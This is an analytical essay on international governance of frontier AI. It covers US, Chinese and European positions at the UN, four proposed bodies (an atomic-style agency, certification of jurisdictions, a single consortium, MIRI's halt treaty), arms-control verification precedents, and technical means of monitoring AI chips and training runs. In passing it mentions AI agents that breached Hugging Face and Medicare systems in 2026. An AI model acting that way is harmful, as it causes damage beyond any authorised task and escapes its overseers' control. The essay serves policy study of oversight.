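The United States has been the clearest opponent of central authority. In 2025 it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive". White House science adviser Michael Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that AI governance "must be local" and that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. He argued that focusing AI policy on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries. In his view, obsessions with risk become excuses for centralization and make the use of AI for tyranny more likely. He accepted, however, that some domestic rules help earn public trust.

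The US position did not soften that autumn, even as incidents accumulated. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the same session, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral risk framework with independent oversight. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported that the United States also planned to press other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

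China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that states should soon form a global framework with broad consensus, and he criticized exclusive "small circles" in technology (Shang). It is less clear that China would accept strict international control. Fu also said that each country has the right to choose its own AI technology. Two months later he opposed using technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Under these principles, China could support a large UN forum but still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

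European governments ask for more international oversight, although they disagree with China about what the UN should say. France's foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN and to establish a global mechanism for AI governance (Shang). France had also joined Slovenia, Denmark and Greece in a December 2025 statement on the security risks of irresponsible AI use (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*). Yet in November 2026 the EU objected to a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. Russia introduced the draft, which may account for some of the opposition (Mills 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Russia wants each state to set its own controls.

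Britain has been the most ambitious of the middle powers. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). CERRE finds that middle powers generally favor international harmonization through non-binding rules. A single set of standards would be compatible with this, since shared standards can be voluntary.

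States of the Global South have no single position, but many want a larger say and better access to the technology. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia as well as China and Russia, called for global AI governance that centers on the UN, respects national laws and helps developing countries build their own capacity. Chesterman notes that when India hosted the AI summit in 2026, it emphasized impact and sharing the benefits among countries. Poorer states might therefore join a central body readily but resist one that only imposes restrictions.

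The November draft resolution tested this support in practice. It passed in committee by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Only 43% of the states that took part voted for it, even though it created no inspectors and set no limits on developers. Some states may have objected to the sponsor or the wording rather than to the UN's role, but a strict universal treaty still looks a long way off.

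Smaller agreements are making more progress. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the United States and China had reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, in the same season that Kratsios warned against any drift toward global governance. The United States evidently does not object to every agreement with its main rival.

### Is structure the wrong question?

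Redesigning institutions may achieve little if the main obstacle is that powerful states don't want limits. Cihon and colleagues concede that the problem "may not be structural, but geopolitical". A new central body could leave the same struggle in place and make it more complex.

Chesterman makes a related objection in his review of Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Maas argues that pessimism too often paralyzes debates about governing AI. He thinks societies can do better by studying how technology changes society and law, and how existing regimes interact. He offers tools for choosing among institutions but declines to recommend one blueprint. Chesterman admires the analysis but objects to the word "we", which he finds more than 400 times in the book. He writes that explaining why humanity needs global governance is different from explaining why those with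 power would create it.

Chesterman thinks the decisive power increasingly lies with a few companies, which control both the systems and the expertise needed to regulate them. His example is the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. Maas's book discusses private companies mainly as participants in state-based institutions. Chesterman suggests Maas might answer that the book is about the technology rather than the firms that develop it.

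Chesterman is right that a treaty can't assume the companies will obey. But they operate under national laws, and most of the leading ones are American, so their power makes the US government's cooperation more important. An international body could set a limit and leave the US and Chinese governments to impose it on the companies in their territory. Two company leaders, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have asked the Security Council for common standards. But it is easier to ask for standards in general than to accept a particular one that delays a product, so their companies' responses to specific texts will be a better test of their support.

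Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, goes further and argues that strategic AI has no regime complex at all. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that match or exceed people across many kinds of task. Max separates "low" AGI, which companies sell to the public, from "high" AGI, which states build for military and intelligence purposes. Overlapping institutions govern low AGI, but high AGI belongs to opposed security blocs with no shared norms, openness or means of verification. Max therefore expects cooperation on commercial AI to continue for a long time alongside an arms race.

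This is a useful warning against treating NATO and a standards committee as parts of one system. But the division is less clear for frontier AI, because the same general-purpose model can write software for a shop and plan operations for an army. A rule about such a model would affect both of Max's categories. Max accepts that states fight over where the boundary lies. Chesterman mentions a public dispute in 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which did not want the military to use its Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

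Later events have also weakened Max's main precedent, a 2020 study of EU-Russia relations in which trade and energy cooperation survived a security crisis. Much of that cooperation collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so commercial cooperation on AI may be more fragile than Max predicts. But opposed blocs can sometimes agree on strict rules for strategic weapons. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

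### What institutions can change without coercion

The usual reply to these objections is that states act on what they know and expect, as well as on how powerful they are. Robert Keohane, who later helped develop the theory of experimentalist governance, argued in his 1984 book *After Hegemony* that institutions can help rivals cooperate by reducing their uncertainty about one another, even if no dominant state enforces the rules. Krasner's definition of a regime uses a similar idea, since it refers to converging expectations.

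The earlier game between two jurisdictions, without market penalties, shows how this could work. Each side got 3 if both were strict, 1 if both were lax, 4 if it alone was lax and 0 if it alone was strict. Now suppose a trusted scientific body convinces both that being lax carries a 30% chance of a disaster that would wipe out their gains. The expected payoff from being lax falls from 4 to 2.8 if the other side is strict, and from 1 to 0.7 if the other side is also lax. If p is the probability that the other side is strict, being strict is now better when 3p > 2.8p + 0.7(1 − p), or when p is above about 78%.

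Suppose each side begins only 40% confident that the other is strict. An institution issues compliance reports, which come back clean 90% of the time for a strict state and 30% of the time for a lax one. One clean report raises confidence to 67%, which is still too low to make strict rules the better choice. A second, independent clean report raises it to 86%, which is high enough for both sides. The reports change each side's best choice without the institution punishing anyone or changing how many chips either side owns.

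This example depends on governments believing the institution, and that first step already fails in Washington. In 2025 Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). If an administration sees little danger in racing, its payoffs stay as they were in the original game, and strict rules aren't worthwhile for it however much it trusts the other side. A powerful state can also refuse to supply the information that the reports need. Evidence from its own agencies or companies might persuade it where a UN panel could not, particularly after a serious, unexpected incident.

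## What single bodies have been proposed for frontier AI?

No international body yet has power over frontier AI developers, but researchers have designed several since 2023. Some would help companies build frontier AI safely, while others would stop them from building it. Four designs cover most of the range:

- Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), backed by an agreement on chip exports. Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it in 2025.
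- Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an organization that certifies whole jurisdictions, much as aviation authorities do.
- Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium*, propose a single multinational laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced development.
- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, and define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

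| | Atomic-style agency | Certified jurisdictions | Consortium | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Very large training runs and exports of the best AI chips | How governments oversee civilian AI | All development of the most advanced AI | Training above a size limit, chip clusters and some research |
| Who belongs | Probably US allies at first, without China | States that meet the standards | States that sign | The United States and China, then as many others as possible |
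| Who decides | The agency on standards, members on chip exports | The organization on certificates, members on trade | The member states together | The United States and China, unanimously |
| How it checks compliance | Remote monitoring, later visits to data centers | Reviews of national oversight | Left open | Chip tracking, inspectors and national intelligence services |
| What a violator loses | New advanced chips | Access to members' markets, and perhaps chips | Left open | Chips and trade, and in the last resort the facility itself |
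| What the body may not do | Police ordinary computing | License companies or govern military AI | Restrict narrow AI | Overrule the United States or China |

### An atomic agency for AI

Academics, companies and world leaders, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, proposed an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023. Belfield thought that critics had attacked the idea before anyone worked it out in detail, and tried to supply the detail. The plan has three layers:

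1. Each country regulates its own developers. They notify the government before any training run above about 10²⁶ operations (the individual calculations that chips perform). Over time, notification could turn into a required risk assessment and then into a need for permission.
2. An International AI Agency turns these national rules into common standards and checks whether countries apply them.
3. Countries that make the best AI chips export them in large quantities only to countries that the agency finds compliant.

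The third layer copies the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states outside the IAEA's safeguards. Belfield expects a similar ban on chip exports to hurt the countries it excludes, because a stockpile of chips goes out of date within a few years. A country that later complied could start buying again. The agreement would cover only about 1 in 400,000 of the world's chips.

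The agency would also promote frontier AI and share its benefits, following the IAEA's similar double mandate for nuclear energy. This would give countries that don't build frontier AI a reason to join. Belfield counts 178 of the 193 UN members in the IAEA. But an agency that promotes the technology may be slow to admit that a system is too dangerous to build.

The chip penalty works best against importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Belfield expects to resent it, and worst against the United States, where most frontier AI comes from. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off American companies, but both depend on the United States for their security. Belfield thinks China would probably start outside the agency because of rivalry, fears of espionage and Chinese anger over existing chip controls. Those controls give China no way to regain access to the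 best chips, but under Belfield's plan it could do so by accepting checks.

Belfield expected the agency to grow out of the national testing institutes and the AI summits, with inspections coming last. The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model for inspections. The United States has since moved away from the path Belfield expected by rejecting global governance of AI. The chip controls have survived, so the plan's penalties for countries are further along than the guidance that would explain how to comply.

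### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would judge governments. Their main model is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines, but does not license airlines itself. Other governments penalize poor oversight by restricting flights from the countries responsible. The Financial Action Task Force works similarly against money laundering. It lists countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business with them.

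For AI, members would ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if AI had played a part in the supply chain. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialized chips. Trager and colleagues suggested making both rules a condition of certification, so that each new member would make it more costly for other countries to stay out.

Governments would give up less under this design than under an inspectorate. International reviewers would deal mainly with a country's regulator, and the regulator would deal with the companies. The design can also cover systems that nobody sells, which a simple product ban cannot, provided the standards require regulators to supervise what companies run internally. The weak point is the regulator. A government could pass good laws, earn its certificate and then enforce them leniently against its leading company, and reviewers who saw mostly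 paperwork might not notice.

The trade penalty has also become harder to use. AI now helps make so many goods and services that a literal ban would stop much of a country's exports. Members might impose one on a small economy but would hesitate to impose one on the United States or China. The design also covers only civilian AI, so a defense ministry could train the same kind of model without affecting its country's certificate.

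Nobody has founded the organization. Belfield calls it the substantive proposal most similar to the atomic-style agency and describes the two as points on a spectrum, since the organization would review jurisdictions and the agency would monitor companies and computing clusters. Both could withhold chips as a penalty, but Belfield's agency would rely on this much more heavily and would not impose the organization's wider ban on imports.

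### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went furthest toward centralizing AI development itself. They proposed a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would impose a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. The consortium would be highly secure, focus on safety, and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still build narrow systems.

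A single laboratory is attractive because it would have nobody to race. In the earlier example, ten developers together had a 9.6% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Replacing them with one equally careful laboratory would reduce that to 1%. The gain would disappear if the laboratory were nearly ten times as dangerous as any one of the developers. That could happen if it combined all their chips and staff and moved much faster than any of them had, with no competitor able to expose its mistakes.

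Hausenloy and colleagues chose not to address whether a moratorium was politically feasible or what legal rules would enforce it. These are the hardest questions, because the design reduces risk only if nobody else builds advanced AI. They offered the design as a vision of where governance might end up, and it is fairer to judge it that way than as a plan governments could have adopted in 2023.

No government has taken up the proposal, but parts of it reappear in later work. Belfield's paper includes a smaller version, in which the United States, its allies and their companies run frontier training together and seek agreements with adversaries only at the end. This would reduce competition among American companies, but the race with China would continue. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose. Miotti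 later co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan that begins with preventing superintelligence for 20 years.

### A treaty to stop

MIRI's draft limits training runs by the number of operations they use. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an article-by-article account published in May, also lists a ban on post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10²³ operations.

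These limits are strict enough to rule out GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twenty times MIRI's maximum. Belfield's rules would start at 10²⁶, a hundred times that maximum. Both plans borrow from nuclear treaties, but Belfield's would allow successors to today's frontier models, while MIRI's would rule them out.

The draft also requires owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would reach the monitoring threshold in roughly two weeks but would need about four years to reach the banned level. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but would be a slow way to build a frontier model.

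Limits on computing power become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about four years a training run within the legal limit could match one that takes a hundred times as much computing today. They therefore also want to restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make the halt last. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would make such research easier to monitor.

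An Executive Council would govern the agreement by unanimous consent, with the United States and China as its first members. Under the council, a technical body would track chips, monitor approved training runs and pause any it found concerning. The body's director could change key limits in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless the council agreed. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

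MIRI's idea of the central body seems to have become more modest. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk given in August 2025, proposed an international body that would monitor development and enforce the training bans. Under the November draft, the technical body coordinates, while the United States and China also check each other with their own intelligence services. In the 2026 summary, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each monitored run on site. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the same campaign's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, envisions different treaties covering different parts. The design with the harshest limits of the four therefore has a fairly weak central body, because the two governments keep the real authority.

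The arrangement suits countries that don't trust each other, but if the council must be unanimous, the United States or China could presumably block a finding that it had cheated. The other would then have to act alone, which the draft allows. Given credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, members may impose sanctions and, if all else fails, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facility. The council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate. The threat of an attack might deter a small country, but attacking a nuclear power could start the war that the agreement is meant to prevent.

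Withdrawal requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the other members may make sure that the departing state can't pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. A government that was leaving in order to build superintelligence would probably have little reason to do so.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of the drawbacks of their proposal: the world would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could misuse the power to track researchers. They argue in response that privately controlled superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They also concede that the political will does not exist yet.

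The draft also lets people keep using existing models, which has since become a problem. Its authors warned that once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. A limit on new training would not have affected the agents that breached Hugging Face in 2026, because they came from existing systems.

### What people asked for in autumn 2026

Many public figures compared AI to nuclear technology in autumn 2026, but few asked for any of these bodies. The most quoted call came from Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated for UN Secretary-General. A-Baki told the news agency AFP on 16 September that the world should regulate AI as it does nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

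Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), from Lithuania, gives a fuller account of A-Baki's position. She wanted regulation to start immediately, more public awareness, and an agreement between the United States and China on the future of the technology, but she named no agency, inspections or penalties. The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't fill in these details, because the world has no single approach to those weapons. Most states have renounced them, five may keep them under the NPT, and a few others have built them outside it. A-Baki is also not the favorite to lead the UN. In late November, Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026) put Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica first and Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, second.

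Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the international body that inspects for chemical weapons, pointed out in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that humanity had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. These two precedents suggest different institutions, because nuclear inspectors look for states that cheat, while health agencies mostly rely on states to report outbreaks that the states also want to stop.

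Other calls were more detailed but did not propose a central agency. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) spoke for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. He asked every country to license developers, make them liable for harm and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. National governments would do all of this. *Statement* also reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September that AI must stay under human control, which is a principle rather than a design for governance.

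In October, about 400 scientists made the proposal closest to a real inspectorate. They wanted an international safety body to inspect AI systems and isolate models from the internet, according to *Cientistas pedem órgão global para fiscalizar sistemas de IA avançada* (Antonelli, 2026). None of the four designs includes this kind of isolation. It might have prevented the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, but a model without internet access would be useless for much of what customers pay for.

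In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a framework for managing AI risk within a year, starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that frontier systems needed common baselines and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He cited nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies that people trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A central agency could do this work, but several bodies could also share it.

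### Does AI spread too easily for nuclear-style control?

Skeptics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification was practically impossible. He said that advanced projects may be secret and that AI has a huge number of users, spreads fast, often has both civilian and military uses, and can be built into many other systems.

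Belfield had answered a similar objection, that AI is software while uranium is a physical material, by noting that training a model takes expensive chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity, even though the finished model is software. By some measures, the AI supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one. Each sensitive good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control club, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are carried out by only one to three companies. Belfield used figures available in 2024, but the UN panel's 2026 figures on chip suppliers suggest that the concentration has lasted.

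Belfield's reply works for training, which a handful of companies do in places that satellites can see, but Kozyulin's objection works for finished models. Ten bombs take about ten times as much uranium as one, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. An agency that controls chips therefore has to act before a dangerous model exists or leaks, while nuclear inspectors can still do useful work after a country has built its first bomb.

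Better algorithms could also erode the advantage that Belfield describes. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 41 in five years, few enough to hide easily. Belfield acknowledges that large algorithmic gains would weaken the case for the plan. Chip controls could therefore work for several years, but they probably can't support a permanent regime unless governments also restrict research, which only the MIRI draft proposes.

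Belfield answered two other criticisms less convincingly. Critics said that states agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Belfield saw remarkable agreement among key states that frontier AI could threaten national security, and expected tests to settle much of the remaining disagreement. By 2026 there was more evidence of danger, but US officials were dismissing existential risk. Critics also called the IAEA a failure, and Belfield replied that most assessments find it remarkably successful. It has done well at setting standards and monitoring declared facilities, but North Korea still built a bomb, and a single failure of that kind with frontier AI could be catastrophic.

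### Which objections apply to which body

The four designs centralize different things. Belfield's agency centralizes standards and monitoring, Trager's organization centralizes judgments about governments, and the consortium centralizes development. MIRI's draft gives two states a veto over development. A good argument against one design may therefore be weak against another.

The fear that one mistaken approval would apply everywhere is most serious for the consortium, which would both build the system and decide whether it is safe. It applies much less to certification, because national regulators would still judge each system separately and could disagree. The fear of stolen trade secrets is a reason to oppose data center inspections but hardly applies to a review of a country's laws. Kozyulin's point about copying is a problem for any body that allows dangerous models to exist. It is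 less of a problem for the MIRI draft, which aims to prevent such models from being trained, but that draft depends much more on finding secret projects.

US opposition is a problem for every design, but to different degrees. The halt and the consortium can't work without the United States. Belfield's agency might still set standards among other countries, though it would lose most of its leverage over chips. Certification could begin with the European Union and other large importers, because its main penalty is loss of access to their markets. That could give American companies a reason to comply even if the United States never joined.

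## Do verifying and enforcing limits on catastrophic risk require a central authority?

Each of these designs needs someone to check whether developers are staying within a limit, and someone who can stop those who aren't. A single institution could do both, but arms treaties have usually divided the work. The work consists of seven steps, and a central body would help with some much more than others. In the table, a central body is "necessary" for a step if states could not take that step without one, and "dispensable" if they have managed well enough without one before.

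| Step | What it means for frontier AI | Role of a central body | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the limit | Agree on, say, a maximum size for training runs | Dispensable | States need a common text, which they can negotiate without an agency |
| Declare facilities and chips | List data centers and the owners of chips | Useful | One registry can follow a chip across borders |
| Inspect | Visit sites and read monitoring equipment | Dispensable for two states, useful for many | Rivals can inspect each other, but most states can't inspect either of them |
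| Analyze | Work out what the chips were doing | Useful | A shared method stops each side from choosing the evidence that suits it |
| Judge a breach | Decide whether the evidence shows a violation | Useful | Otherwise the accuser and the accused each rule on their own case |
| Impose a penalty | Withhold chips, restrict trade or shut down a system | Dispensable | Governments control trade, chips and courts |
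| Revise the limit | Change the number as the technology improves | Close to necessary for many states | Governments take too long to ratify each change separately |

These judgments draw mainly on nuclear, missile and chemical treaties. Inspectors under those treaties had physical objects to count, so they are better evidence about who should take each step than about how well that step would work for AI.

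### Two rivals inspecting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned their intermediate-range missiles, without any international agency. They exchanged lists of missiles and bases. Each then sent its own inspectors to check the lists, watch the other side destroy its missiles and visit former bases at short notice. Inspectors also kept watch outside one missile plant in each country for up to 13 years. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

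The inspectors sometimes needed special equipment. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how experts built a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads. The paper adds that AI has no comparable measurement to reveal a harmful system before it does harm.

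A later treaty, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and gave every missile a unique identifier, much as a chip registry would for chips. Both treaties also forbade interference with the other side's satellites, a rule Scher and colleagues borrow for their proposed halt to superintelligence.

Mutual inspection worked less well when the two sides disagreed about a violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, and Russia denied it. The two sides could discuss complaints in a joint commission, but nobody could rule on them, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. New START inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An arrangement that depends on two governments can stop working when their relations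 worsen, which may be when they need it most.

Mutual inspection also becomes unwieldy as membership grows. Two states form one pair, but 10 form 45 pairs and 30 form 435. A central inspectorate for 30 states would need only 30 relationships. This advantage matters less for AI because the United States and China have most of the computing power and could inspect each other. But all other states would have to rely on what those two governments chose to tell them, and both might prefer to keep quiet about an accident.

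### Three tests of the atomic agency

The IAEA's inspectors compare a state's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements on site, and use cameras and environmental samples to look for anything missing from the records. The agency's 35-member board can rule by vote that a state has broken its obligations, and no member has a veto. The board can withdraw the agency's technical help, but for anything stronger it refers the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Rulings on violations and decisions on stronger penalties are therefore made by different bodies with different voting rules.

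Iraq showed the limits of checking only what a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a secret weapons program in a country that the IAEA had been inspecting for years. The agency then wrote a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but each state can choose whether to accept it. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later, and their own searches afterward supported the agency's finding. A central inspectorate can evidently be more accurate than a great power's intelligence services without changing what that power does.

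In 1992 the inspectors' measurements of plutonium in North Korea did not match the government's declaration, so the agency demanded access to two more sites. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council, which only called on the government to reconsider. The Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions, and eleven countries set up their own monitoring team to replace it.

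The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach in 2005, and the Council had imposed several rounds of sanctions, which it agreed to lift as part of the deal. If a party to the deal reported a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognize them. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Israel began its attack one day after the board had again found Iran in breach.

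An AI agreement could copy snapback, which formally removes the veto but can't make a major power apply sanctions it opposes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also points out that it is difficult to back such agencies with enforcement during geopolitical tension, although states consider the agencies' inspections indispensable.

### An inspection power that nobody used

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stronger formal inspection power. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, which may not refuse. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Yet no member requested one in the first 25 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Governments may have feared retaliation, or embarrassment if inspectors found nothing. The power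 may still have deterred some violations, but the lack of requests doesn't show whether it did.

For AI, letting the inspectorate start such an inspection itself seems wise, so that no single government has to make the accusation. The OPCW has achieved more through routine inspections. By 2023 it had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared.

OPCW members have also found a way around a veto. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint OPCW-UN team that identified who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The next year, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW do this work itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organization. This was a mild penalty for using chemical weapons, but members had judged a breach despite the opposition of a permanent Security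 Council member.

### Parallel export controls

Export-control groups operate with even less formal structure. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1974, has no inspectors, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Members agree by consensus on a list of sensitive goods, and each then grants or refuses export licenses under its own law. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, so that they don't make the same sale without consulting it.

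Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than many people feared. According to Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Supplier controls were only one of several efforts to stop the spread, so it is hard to say how much they helped.

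Parallel controls should suit AI chips, because companies in only a few countries can make the best ones. Without a treaty, the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and ASML's most advanced machines have also come under export controls. But suppliers' clubs give buyers no say, and they work only on goods that have to cross a border, so they can't restrain a country that makes its own chips or already has enough of them.

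### What a verifier of AI could check today

Anyone verifying an international AI agreement would have to confirm that developers' declared uses of large amounts of computing power follow the rules and that no such uses go undeclared, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblowers, and think states could eventually combine them. They leave open which organization should do the checking.

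Much of the technology for verifying and enforcing limits is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 hardware measures by how close they are to practical use and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known facilities than on locating unknown ones.

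| What a verifier wants to know | How it could find out | How ready the method is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | The time it takes to answer a trusted server | Needs engineering but no basic research | Ansari |
| What a data center is doing | Power use, network traffic, billing records and visits | Rough versions exist | Ansari |
| What happened in a training run | Repeating parts of the run, or counters built into chips | Still in research | Ansari |
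| Whether the declarations are complete | Sales records, satellite images and intelligence | Works best for large sites | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| What employees know | Whistleblower programs and interviews | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness | Baker and colleagues |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signals have traveled at most 3,000 km round trip, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. One exporting country could do this alone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips passed the House Foreign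 Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The paper also suggests that manufacturers could add the function through a software update.

Software can detect AI training in a data center from typical patterns of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such software has recognized training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model when operators were cooperating. Even at that accuracy, most flags would be wrong if violations are rare. Suppose the software checks 1,000 large computing jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs. It would flag nine or ten of these, but also about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Someone has to investigate each flag before accusing a government of cheating, and the accused government has to find that investigator credible.

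It is harder to prove what happened during a training run. In one method, the developer saves copies of the model during training, and a verifier later repeats parts of the run to see whether the results match. Researchers still have to make this efficient and secure at the scale of frontier models. Chips could also count their own operations, but Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so a treaty signed today could not rely on them for at least five and a half years. For the interim, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that rivals could check the record later without agreeing on a processor they both trust. The design is still schematic.

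Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could probably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think existing chips are the main difficulty, because the concentrated supply chain makes it feasible to track new ones from the factory. Starting a registry today would therefore make it easier to track chips under a later treaty.

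Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that they will be critical if states need verification soon. A central body might help by receiving reports from employees who don't trust their own government to handle them.

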